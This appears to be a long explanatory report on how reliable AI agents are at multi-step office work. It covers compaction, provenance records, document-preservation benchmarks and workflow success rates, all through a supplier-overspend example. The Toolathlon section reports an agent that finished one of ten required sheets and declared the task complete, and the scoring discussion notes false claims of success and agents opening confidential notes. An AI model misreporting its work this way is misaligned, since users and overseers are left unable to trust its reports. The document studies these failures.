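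The agent can resume from a file only if the file still exists and the agent can find it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping an index that records the command that produced each file, with locations that remain valid after a restart. Anthropic's containers last for 30 days, but the harness has to save the container's ID to access the files again.

The saved file can also become outdated. If the finance department books another Norvane invoice after lunch, a file from the morning won't include it. MCP only partly addresses this. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a server must set a time limit for reusing its tool list and the documents it provides as *resources*, but not the results of ordinary tool calls. A spending total can therefore come with no indication of how long it will stay correct.

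**Notes.** An agent can also write down what it has learned, which takes less space than the full results but depends on its judgment of what matters. If it notes "cap €240,000" without the contract's name, it can't later check whether an amendment raised the cap. *Folio* (2026) describes a more careful format with three kinds of entry. A *finding* contains one fact and the handle of the result it came from, a *note* records a judgment, and a *rule* records a constraint that must hold throughout the task. If the agent doubts a finding, it can use the handle to look up the one row it needs.

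A *handle* is a short identifier for data stored outside the model's context. Labate, Azevedo and colleagues at IBM put a wrapper around each tool so that the model could pass handles instead of data (*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, 2025). The wrapper replaces any handle in the tool's arguments with the stored data, then runs the original tool. If the result is large, the wrapper stores it and gives the model a new handle.

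Labate and colleagues tested handles on a chemistry task in which one tool describes a molecule as a grid of 2,097,152 numbers and another searches for molecules with similar grids. With ordinary calls, the first result was far too large for the model, and passing it on would have taken an estimated 20.8 million tokens. With handles, the whole task took an average of 1,234 tokens and 34 seconds over 50 runs. Handles also saved tokens and time when the data was small enough for the model. Extracting the ingredients from a product's safety data sheet took 842 tokens instead of 6,411, and 11 seconds instead of 43. The researchers did not report accuracy scores.

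A model can miscopy a handle too, but this mistake is much easier to catch. If it writes `invoices-7f3b` instead of `invoices-7f3a`, the lookup probably fails and returns an error, while a wrong amount in a spreadsheet cell produces no error. However, a model that only passes handles doesn't read the data, so it can pass on an empty list without detecting the problem.

A handle from an MCP server normally works only with that server. The mail service can't use the document store's handle for the Norvane contract, so something in between, such as the harness or a program, has to fetch the file and pass it on. IBM's wrappers avoid this by giving all the tools one shared memory. But that memory is temporary, so an agent that restarts has to rerun the tools unless the harness has saved the data.

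### Compaction

In compaction, the agent pauses while a model summarises the earlier part of a long session, and the summary replaces the original text. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that many systems do this well before the context window is full, because models become less accurate as their input grows.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much compacting an agent's history impairs its ability to finish a task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped one successful run of each a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then compacted the history to about 10% of its length, and the original agent tried to finish the task from the compacted version.

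The agent succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5. Keeping only a tenth of the history is a severe test, and the agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed. In more than 90% of the failures it used all of those steps, so it might have finished some of them if it had been allowed more.

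The results depended heavily on where the agent had stored its earlier work. In programming tasks, it had already saved much of its work in files. Its success rate rose from 64.0% after early compaction to 86.1% after late compaction, even though there was more history to summarise. In web research, the findings were only in the context, and the success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% between early and late compaction. The team also ran the programming tasks without a summary. The agent solved 71.9% of them with the files as they stood three quarters of the way through, but only 15.6% when the team reset the files.

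Office tasks had the lowest average, about 32%, but this figure is uncertain because there were only 25 tasks, all from an internal test suite. Based on the other results, saving the contract terms and invoices to files before compaction seems a sensible precaution for the Norvane review.

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare the summaries with the original histories, and checked some of its judgments by hand. The summaries preserved 69% of the information needed to continue, omitted 25% and distorted 6%. Agents that failed were more likely to repeat finished work when important facts were missing. Distortions led some agents to treat an unconfirmed idea as settled. In the Norvane review, "a blog says Norvane may have a new owner" could become "Norvane has a new owner", and the agent would have no reason to check it. Compaction can also drop an instruction from the user.

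*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent can't find these errors by rereading the summary, because it no longer has the history to compare it with. Developers' prompts for summaries may add to the problem. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) looked at 29 compaction prompts and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The summarising model may then make up a plan, which the agent can't distinguish from an established fact. The proposed remedy is to check each entry against the history while it is still available, and remove any that the history doesn't support. Keeping the full history in a file would also let the agent look up a doubtful entry later.

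### Which method works best?

In LOCA-bench, Zeng and colleagues tried several of these methods on the same tasks. The table shows the results with 128,000 tokens of data. "Memory files" are notes that the agent can create, read and change.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
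| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Memory files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Programmatic tool calling scored highest in this table for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and tied for the highest score for Gemini. It also reduced GPT-5.2's average run from 141,000 to 102,000 tokens. The tools here returned real data, unlike those in the PwC study, so the result is better evidence that code helps carry results between tools. The higher scores may be partly because a program can loop through every page of a product list, while the model on its own might stop after the first.

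With 75 test cases, one case is worth 1.3 points, so the small differences mean little. The test is also weak evidence about compaction for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Their harness compacted the history only at 200,000 tokens, and their runs without compaction were much shorter on average, so in many cases compaction probably never happened.

The implementation also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% on its own, 40.0% with the researchers' version of programmatic tool calling and 49.3% with Anthropic's. In the Claude Agent harness, which has compaction and subagents, it scored 26.7%. The model sometimes started subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself with less room left in its context.

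None of these scores measures how well an agent resumes after an interruption. If the Norvane review stops just after the email call, the agent's notes may not record that the memo was sent, so the agent should check the sent-mail folder before trying again. The harness can make this easier by logging each intended change before the call and adding the message's ID when the mail service replies.

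### Tracing one figure back to its source

Suppose the finance director reads in the memo that the company overspent by €22,480 and wants to know where the figure came from. A citation of the contract and the finance system tells her where to look. A *provenance* record goes further and shows which calls supplied the data and what happened to it on the way. For this figure it could look like this:

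```json
{"figure": "EUR 22,480",
 "location": "Norvane memo, paragraph 2",
 "calculation": "spending - cap",
 "code_run": "run-4",
 "inputs": [
  {"name": "spending", "value": 262480,
   "call": "read_spending",
   "arguments": {"supplier": "Norvane Packaging", "year": 2025},
   "read_at": "2026-11-24 09:14",
   "saved_result": "norvane_invoices.json"},
  {"name": "cap", "value": 240000,
   "call": "find_contract",
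   "arguments": {"supplier": "Norvane Packaging"},
   "read_at": "2026-11-24 09:13",
   "source": "Norvane_2024.pdf, clause 7, signed"}]}
```

The harness should write as much of this record as possible, because it handles every call and result, while a model that describes its own work afterwards may get the details wrong. Some of the necessary links already exist. In programmatic tool calling, each call carries the ID of the code run that made it, according to Anthropic's documentation. The July version of MCP describes how requests can carry a shared trace ID, so an administrator can match the finance system's log to the agent's.

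The record of how a result was produced depends heavily on how the data moved between tools. If a program subtracted the cap from the spending, the code shows exactly how the two inputs produced the result. If the model read both figures and wrote €22,480 into the memo, the harness records what the model read and wrote, but the connection has to be inferred. Matching numbers are a good clue, although two sources can contain the same number.

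Statements in words are even harder to trace. The claim that Norvane has a new owner may have passed through a search result, a subagent's report and a compaction summary before it reached the memo, with different wording each time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a research survey, notes that current methods often cover a whole answer or step instead of single claims. It describes reliable tracing through a long series of such changes as an unsolved problem.

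The director or an auditor with access to the files can check the overspend by following the record back to the 41 invoices and adding them up again. The arguments of the first call also show that the agent searched only for "Norvane Packaging". If the finance system holds more invoices under the supplier's old name, the subtraction in the memo is correct but the actual overspend is larger than €22,480.

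## How well do models preserve the documents they edit?

The renewals spreadsheet existed before the Norvane review, and other people will use it afterwards. The agent therefore has to enter the right values in one row and leave everything else as it was. Checking that nothing else changed is harder than checking the new values, because much of an office file doesn't show on the screen.

### What an office file contains

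A modern Excel, Word or PowerPoint file is a compressed package of smaller files, mostly in a structured text format called XML. A single spreadsheet cell can have a formula, the formula's last result, a number format and a rule about what users may enter. Other parts of the package hold charts, comments, links to other workbooks and hidden sheets. If the Norvane row shows an overspend of €22,480, the cell might look like this in simplified form:

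```xml
<c r="E18" s="7">
  <f>MAX(0,D18-C18)</f>
  <v>22480</v>
</c>
```

The first line gives the cell's address and style, `f` is the formula, and `v` is its last result. If an agent drops the formula, the cell still shows €22,480, but the figure no longer updates when someone corrects the spending in D18.

A Word document has a similar hidden structure. Heading styles let Word build a table of contents, and comments attach to particular stretches of text. *Tracked changes* keep the old and new wording side by side until someone accepts or rejects the edit:

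```xml
<t>The yearly cap is EUR </t>
<del author="Legal">240,000</del>
<ins author="Legal">260,000</ins>
```

Converting a document to plain text removes most of this. Depending on the converter, the text may contain the old cap, the new one, both or neither, with no sign that the legal department has only proposed the change. A spreadsheet exported as plain values loses its formulas, formats and entry rules. These losses may not matter if the agent only reads the text, because the original file is still intact, but the agent damages the document if it builds a new file from the plain text and saves it over the original.

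A document can also look right on the page but have incorrect underlying formatting. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a numbered list in which an agent has typed "1." and "2." as ordinary characters. Word doesn't treat this as a list, so the numbers don't update when someone inserts an item.

### Rewriting the file or changing one part

The simplest way for a model to edit a document is to write the whole thing out again with the change included. The model then has to copy every sentence that should stay the same, and it can make an error in any of them. Longer documents also require more output. *LEDGER* (2026) points out that regenerating a document of 100,000 tokens means producing 100,000 tokens of output, even if the edit affects one section.

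In a *targeted change*, the model specifies only the place and the new content. Coding agents rely heavily on targeted changes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven such agents, describes several that use exact replacement or a patch. With exact replacement, the model supplies the old passage and the new one, and the harness replaces the old with the new. One agent, Pi, returns an error if the old passage isn't unique. Another, OpenCode, can fall back on approximate matches, which seems risky for contracts, where two clauses may differ by a single word.

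*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for editing manuscripts in LaTeX, a text format that a program compiles into finished pages. The system limits each edit to a short stretch of text and restores the last good version if the result fails a mechanical check. In a stress test, the preservation score was 1.00 with this method and 0.00 without it. The check was specific to manuscripts, and the paper does not establish whether the method would work as well for contracts.

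Checking that an edited file opens doesn't show whether the model preserved its contents. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) tested models on repairing broken document source files. Most repairs that compiled kept the text intact, but between 13.6% and 18.5% of them, depending on the model, lost or altered a substantial part of it. Qwen3.7-max produced the fewest repairs that compiled, but those repairs preserved the text best.

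Targeted changes can also damage a document. Some spreadsheet libraries can't read every part of a workbook, so they drop the unsupported parts when they save it. *DocOps* (2026) calls it *destructive editing* when an agent completes the requested edit but breaks formulas, data-entry rules, styles or other parts of the document's structure.

### DELEGATE-52: twenty edits in a row

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes it as a stress test of delegated work with little human checking between steps. The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The researchers collected 310 real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and wrote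 2,125 editing tasks for them.

The researchers paired every edit with its reverse, so they didn't need thousands of reference documents to check the edits against. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then merge the files back into one ledger in the original order. A perfect model would end up with the document it started from. Each instruction starts a new session, so the model can't refer back to the original when it reverses the edit.

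After each round trip, a program written for that domain breaks the original and reconstructed documents into elements, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients. It then scores how closely they match in meaning, from 0% to 100%. Differences in notation, such as extra spaces, generally don't affect the score. To test the scoring, the researchers removed *K* of a document's *N* blocks and required the score to be no higher than 1 − *K*/*N*. A ledger that lost 10 of 40 entries could therefore score at most 75%.

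The main experiment ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, among the strongest models at the time, corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end. Microsoft puts corruption at 19% to 34% for strong models, but at less than 1% for Python code. Scores had improved quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Current models may well do better than these.

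The researchers also varied the conditions. The table shows how much GPT-5.4 preserved in each case.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Without distracting files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

**Tools.** In the main experiment, the model received all the files in its input and wrote out the edited versions. In the tool test, it could read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four models tested, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, scored 2.7 to 9.1 points lower with tools after 20 edits. They also used two to almost five times as many input tokens. The harness had no dedicated tool for replacing a passage, although a Python program could do this. Microsoft cautions that this simple setup doesn't represent commercial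 products, which can add specialised tools and checks.

**Distracting files.** The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it didn't need. Removing them barely changed GPT-5.4's score after two edits but raised it by 6.3 points after 20, so a test with a single edit would have missed most of this effect.

In a test of document size, the score gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from 7 points after two edits to 31 points after 20. The test used five domains and no distracting files, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the main experiment.

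When the researchers extended the series to 100 edits, the loss slowed but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 had preserved 58.7% by the end. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 preserved about 87% when it repeated the same round trip ten times, compared with 67% when the tasks varied.

These figures don't directly predict damage to the renewals spreadsheet. DELEGATE-52 uses specialised formats that can be read as plain text and excludes generic office documents, so it doesn't test whether models preserve Excel formulas or tracked changes. Many of its tasks also reorganise a whole document, while the Norvane update changes only one row. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2 scored slightly worse on tasks that involved splitting or merging content than on those that involved changing short pieces of text.

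The round-trip score doesn't show whether a model made a mistake in the edit or in its reversal. It can also be high when the model only partly completes an edit, because there is less to reverse. A language model reviewed 12,409 steps and judged 16.7% of them only partly complete, so the benchmark may understate the damage.

### Why the 25% average misleads

If each edit preserved the same share *p* of the content, 75% would remain after 20 edits when

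*p*²⁰ = 0.75, so *p* = 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986.

Each edit would then lose about 1.4%. This suggests slow, steady wear, with little risk from any single edit.

In the experiment, the models preserved the document almost perfectly in many round trips, but in a few they lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. The researchers counted any drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the total loss for the three models named above.

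| Model | Runs with a critical failure after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

More than half of Gemini's runs had no critical failure. An average of 75% could mean that ten documents each lost a quarter of their content, or that six stayed intact and four kept only 37.5%. The second case is closer to what the researchers observed, and it is worse for a manager who has one of those four documents.

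Sparse failures also make occasional checks unreliable. If one of ten round trips damages a ledger, comparing the ledger before and after one randomly chosen trip has only a 10% chance of finding the trip that caused the damage. Comparing versions after every edit would catch the damage before the next edit builds on it.

The type of damage also affects how easily a person can spot it. For weaker models such as GPT-4o, 70% to 73% of the loss was missing content. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, only 22% to 27% was missing, and the rest was present but wrong. A person would probably notice if half the suppliers were missing from the renewals spreadsheet, but three wrong amounts in forty rows would be easy to overlook.

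### Tests on Word files, spreadsheets and slides

WordEval checks the objects and properties inside Word files, which DELEGATE-52 does not test. Its 642 tasks range from making a word bold to inserting a chart and adding data labels. An edit passes only if it has the right effect and leaves certain other properties unchanged, such as the surrounding text or the number of paragraphs.

Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness passed 87.1%, while three human participants averaged 82.8%. The other seven systems scored between 44.5% and 66.7%. All eight systems did worse when a task combined several edits, although Opus 5 fell by only about 3 points. Some failures were unrelated to edit quality. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the OpenCode harness returned no document in 41.7% of cases.

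Park and colleagues found that in 39% of the 59 valid but incorrect documents from Opus 5, the requested object was present but had the wrong setting, such as the wrong footnote numbering. Only five documents had changes in the wrong place or changes that nobody had requested. This is encouraging, but the test documents were artificial and contained only the structure needed for each task, so there was little else to damage. A real contract with comments and years of formatting contains much more that a model could damage.

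In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested edits to more complete files. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, slides and text documents. In one task, the agent has to correct California's electricity total for January in a workbook, then update a slide chart and the conclusions that depend on it. It must not change the raw records or the figures for other states and months. The table shows the number of tasks on which each of three products passed every check.

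| Level | Files | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One file, local edit | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium | Business edits, some across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard | A workbook, a presentation and a text document | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On the hard tasks, the products returned valid files in 46, 50 and 49 cases, but none of those files passed all the checks. These tasks used workbooks with at least 160,000 rows, presentations with more than 100 slides and documents of about 90 pages. They also required the agent to work out which changes had been approved. Many outputs failed on the requested changes as well as on preservation, so the zero pass rates reflect both kinds of failure.

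The easy tasks show preservation more clearly. Codex made the requested change in all 50, but failed eight because a hidden sheet named "Lists" had become visible. That change may be harmless, but it wasn't requested. In a medium task, WorkBuddy's workbook showed the right values but failed a check that its formulas still responded to their source data. The tester reported that the agent had replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with a constant. In another medium task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but left out the condition that the supplier first send a valid invoice.

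Some failures came from errors in the checks. In one case, Codex entered the exact approved value, but the checker rejected it because the reference answer was rounded. No independent reviewers had calibrated the verdicts, and the products didn't all follow the same rules for retries. This makes the scores a poor basis for ranking the products, but the individual cases show how a file can be damaged even when its visible values are correct.

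An agent also needs to understand a workbook to tell which cells depend on a change. GDP.xlsx tests reasoning over professional workbooks, but not editing. The best GDP.xlsx score listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* was 38.3%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Checking the renewals spreadsheet

An automatic check has to test both the requested changes and the parts that should stay the same. In simplified form, Wu and Wu require

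*t*(*W*′) = 1 for every required change *t*, and

*q*(*W*′) = *q*(*W*₀) for every protected property *q*,

where *W*₀ is the original file and *W*′ the edited one. An agent that does nothing satisfies the whole second line, so preservation alone can't be the goal. A combined score can hide damage as well. When Wu and Wu took 50 correct edits and added one unrelated change to each, the files still averaged 90 points out of 100. The strict test rejected them all.

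For the renewals spreadsheet, the harness can keep a copy of the original and compare the two versions after the edit. Suppose the agent had to update only Norvane Packaging's spending, and the comparison finds this:

| Part of the workbook | Before | After | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| D18, Norvane's spending | 231,900 | 262,480 | Requested |
| E18, Norvane's overspend | `=MAX(0,D18-C18)` | 22,480 | Formula lost |
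| E42, total overspend | `=SUM(E2:E41)` | Same formula, result up by 22,480 | Expected consequence |
| "Lists" sheet | Hidden | Visible | Not requested |

Comparing only the displayed values would miss the problem in E18, because 22,480 is the right answer. The program also has to compare formulas, formats and sheet settings. Comparing the raw bytes of the two files would produce too many false alarms, because saving a workbook can rearrange its internal parts without changing its content.

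The harness can test the formulas by opening a second copy, raising D18 by 1,000 and recalculating the workbook. Norvane's overspend and the total both rise by 1,000 if the formulas are intact, but neither changes if E18 contains a constant. The test also catches a total that leaves out row 18, provided the harness specifies which cells should change.

The harness can render each page or slide as an image for a person or a model to inspect. This reveals problems that comparing cells may miss, such as a column too narrow to show its numbers or a chart that covers part of a table. It can't reveal the missing formula, and a program other than Excel may display the workbook differently. Rendering is more useful for slides, where layout is a large part of the content.

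The harness can also check that the other 39 supplier rows, the entry rules and the hidden sheet are unchanged. If the agent enters Norvane Packaging's spending in the row for Norvane Logistics, this check fails even though the amount is correct and every formula works. The list of permitted changes should come from the manager's request before the edit begins. If the agent writes the list afterwards from its own record of changes, the list may include the wrong row, and the check would then miss the error.

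## How often do whole workflows succeed, and at what cost?

An agent can fill in Norvane's spreadsheet row correctly and still fail the review, for instance by emailing the memo to the wrong director. Published whole-task success rates for Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, range from about 12% to about 86%, depending on the benchmark. The rates vary partly because the benchmarks differ in task length and in what they count as success.

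### Scoring a finished task

A *final-state check* is a program that inspects the applications after the agent finishes. For the Norvane review, it could confirm that the spreadsheet row contains €262,480 and that exactly one email went to the finance director. According to *StarHarness* (2026), the business workflow benchmark EnterpriseOps-Gym uses database queries to check records in ServiceNow, an IT support platform.

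Such a check returns the same result every time, but it tests only what its developer thought of. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which presents XLANG Lab's benchmark of long computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the check covers only the places along the route, an agent that submits a driving route would pass too. A final-state check also doesn't examine the agent's steps, so it wouldn't detect that an agent had opened confidential strategy notes while writing a correct memo.

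A *rubric* is a list of criteria, such as "the memo states the contract's yearly cap". Rubrics suit written work better than fixed programs do, because many wordings can be correct, but they miss errors that no criterion covers. Benchmarks often use a *model judge*, a second language model, to decide whether the work meets each criterion. The judge reads the agent's answer and sometimes a record of the agent's tool calls. It can be too strict or too lenient, and if it sees only the answer, it can miss a false claim of success. In OSWorld 2.0, model judges decide 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

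Scoring errors are common enough to matter. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The agent had done the task in 10.7% of the runs, and in 4.7% the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Errors varied with the type of check, and none of the 24 verdicts from WorkArena, which inspects ServiceNow records, was clearly wrong. WebArena had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, largely because it compares answers with a fixed text.

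If the 10.7% applied to the failures of an agent that scored 40%, its real success rate would be about 46%. But the audit covered only failures, so some passes may also be undeserved, which would lower the real rate.

### Toolathlon

Toolathlon, the benchmark on which the model trained in CoreCraft improved, resembles the Norvane review in its mix of applications. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, describe 108 tasks across 32 applications, including Google Calendar, Notion and the data platform Snowflake. The applications offer 604 tools in total, mostly through MCP servers. For each task, the agent gets every tool from the few servers it needs, about 70 tools on average, and takes about 20 *turns*. (In one turn the model writes a response, which may contain several tool calls.)

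Two thirds of the tasks start with existing data, such as a course with dozens of students or an inbox full of homework. The requests are short and leave out a lot. In one, the agent must update a page of job candidates from their résumés. It has to work out the format from existing entries and find out which positions are still open. It can't ask the user, because it is told in its instructions that the user will provide no further information.

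Each task has its own checking script, which compares the final state of the applications with the correct one. Some correct answers change over time, such as the current shareholders of Nvidia, so the scripts for those tasks look them up at the time of the test. Building one task with its script took a graduate student four to six hours.

In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, solving 38.6% of the tasks. GPT-5 solved 30.6%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, solved 20.1%. Giving GPT-5 more reasoning effort didn't help (29.0%). Li and colleagues think that looking at more of the applications matters more in these tasks than thinking longer about what the agent has already seen.

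Many of the failures they describe come from unfinished work:

- A task asked for an analysis of pop singles from the 1940s, with one sheet for each year. Grok-Code-Fast-1 finished 1940, noted that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and declared the task complete after 66 turns.
- Claude Sonnet 4 had to list developers' tasks from a large software project on a Notion page. The page should have had 116 rows, but it had 91.
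- The same model chose the right version of an AI model and uploaded it with its description page, but left out the images that the page displays.

Most models also succeeded less often when a tool returned a very long result, which happened in roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed to lower scores too, but the leading models rarely made them.

Li's team later published Toolathlon-Verified, a revised version dated June 2026, after people reviewed the requests, correct answers and checking scripts. Anthropic tested its models on this version and reported the results in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model). Opus 5 solved 80.6%, Opus 4.8 solved 79.9% and Sonnet 5 solved 74.7%.

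These numbers come from the company's own harness. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists Opus 4.8 at 76.2% and Sonnet 5 at 71.6%. Anthropic attributes the entire gap between the two sets of scores to runs for which the benchmark's harness produced no record, which the leaderboard counts as failures. Opus 4.8 had 11 such runs out of 324.

The models improved less than the rise from 38.6% to 80.6% suggests, because the test also changed. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Opus 4.8 at 59.9% on the original Toolathlon. It scored 16 to 20 points higher on the Verified version. Different harnesses and settings may explain part of this gain, but faulty tasks and scripts probably also lowered the earlier scores.

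### Solving the same task every time

An average success rate of 80% could mean that an agent always solves 80% of the tasks, or that it has an 80% chance on each of them. *pass^k* helps to tell these apart. It is the share of tasks on which all of *k* separate attempts succeed. If an agent has the chance *pᵢ* of solving task *i*, its expected value over *N* tasks is

pass^*k* = (*p*₁*ᵏ* + *p*₂*ᵏ* + … + *p_Nᵏ*)/*N*.

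Opus 5's failures on Toolathlon-Verified cluster on particular tasks. If it had the same 80.6% chance of solving every task, it would solve about 52% of tasks (0.806³) in all three of three attempts and over 99% in at least one. The reported figures are 73.1% for all three (pass^3) and 87.0% for at least one (pass@3).

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of tasks in each group.

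| Outcome of three attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.5, original version | Claude Opus 5, Verified version |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeeded | 22 | 79 |
| One or two succeeded | 34 | 15 |
| None succeeded | 52 | 14 |

Sonnet 4.5 was unpredictable on almost a third of the tasks, and Opus 5 on about a seventh. Both were predictable on the rest, so a company can learn which of its own workflows the agent handles by trying them out. Three successful trials of a workflow predict the result of a fourth better than the average score does.

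They are less useful for predicting how next month's review will go, however. Each attempt in the benchmark starts from almost the same data, while the next supplier may have a scanned contract or invoices under two names. An agent that reviews Norvane correctly three times could still fail on the first supplier with a credit note.

### Twenty steps at 99%

A common argument against long workflows is that small error rates compound. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one error spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A 20-step task would therefore succeed about 82% of the time if each step were 99% reliable, and about 36% of the time if each were 95% reliable.

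The calculation shows how demanding a long task is, but it assumes that the agent never repairs an error. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time and the agent notices and corrects four out of five mistakes. Only 1% of the steps then leave an error behind, and the success rate goes back up to 82%. Correcting those mistakes has the same effect here as making one fifth as many.

The Toolathlon results don't fit the simple formula well. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by average number of turns. Success rates were generally lower in the longer groups, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one. Models whose tool calls failed more often also didn't have clearly lower overall scores, possibly because models can learn how a tool works from its error messages. Within most individual models' runs, though, tool-call errors were associated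 with failure.

An agent is most likely to recover from a problem when the tool reports it. But if the agent reads Norvane's spending for 2024 instead of 2025, the call succeeds and nothing prompts the agent to check the result. *EmailBench* shows how large the difference between a successful call and a successful task can be.

### Email tasks, short tool tasks and business workflows

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 email and calendar tasks. The Microsoft team built an artificial mailbox inspired by the public emails of the energy company Enron, with 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. In one task, the agent has to create a folder with three subfolders for different projects and sort the matching messages into them.

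Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its calls ran without an error. It made 5.7 calls per task on average, so about 98% of the tasks would have succeeded if every call that ran had been the right one and none had been missing. Its pass rate fell from 37.7% on tasks with one type of data, such as messages, calendar or contacts, to 34.0% with two types and 16.7% with three.

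The 33.5% is a poor estimate of how often an email agent succeeds in practice. Reading a message always returned its original state, so an agent that moved a message and then checked could see it still in the old place. For 54 tasks, the agents lacked some of the tools or the right user account, yet they passed these more often than the rest (Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of these tasks and 28.3% of the others). They also did worst on the tasks labelled easiest. All this suggests the scoring needs work. An agent could pass a task with half the available points if it met every critical requirement, so some passes were for incomplete work. Singh and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't include the strongest models of summer 2026.

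For one current model, results on two other benchmarks lie even further apart:

| | MCP Atlas | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | The data company Scale AI | The automation company Zapier |
| Typical length | Three to six turns | Dozens of calls that depend on each other |
| What the scoring checks | Claims in the final answer | The final state of simulated applications |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 26.0% |
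| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 17.0% |
| Source of the scores | Anthropic's own tests | The benchmark's leaderboard |

MCP Atlas has 1,000 tasks and more than 40 MCP servers. The agent has to find the right tools, call them and combine the results into an answer. Opus 5 covered 89.1% of the expected claims on average, so Anthropic concludes that most of its failures were partial.

AutomationBench puts the agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, including a customer database, Slack and Google Workspace. The tasks follow workflow patterns from Zapier's customers in sales, finance, human resources and other departments. The agent gets a single instruction, has to search for the right functions, and must obey company policies that it finds in documents. Some records are deliberately misleading. A task passes only if every check on the final state succeeds. The leaderboard uses private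 tasks, so developers can't tune their models to them.

The Norvane review is about as long as an MCP Atlas task, but its consequences are more like those of an AutomationBench task because it ends with a changed spreadsheet and a sent email. OfficePrism's best score, 76.4% on tasks within one department, suggests that agents can often make such changes correctly when the request is clear. AutomationBench scores are probably low in large part because of the hidden policies and misleading records in its tasks, which are also common in real companies.

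Few benchmarks use work that employees delegated to agents. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 852 tasks built from real workplace sessions with agents. On 120 tasks the team checked by hand, the best combination, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, scored 0.663 out of 1. The score combines fixed rules with a rubric, so it isn't the share of tasks the agent finished. Outsiders can't check the score because the files contain confidential company information and the team hasn't released them.

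### When most of the work is done

In OSWorld 2.0, the agent operates a real desktop by mouse, keyboard and code. The benchmark has 108 tasks, which would take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in the mailbox, matching them with bank charges, and looking up the employee's details in an older claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.

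Each task has about 27 checkpoints. *Full completion* is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the *partial score* is the average credit for the checkpoints. In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a close partial score, 49.5%, but completed only 13.0% in full. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes.

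According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. They rarely had trouble with clicking or programming. They spent less than 7% of their activity noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

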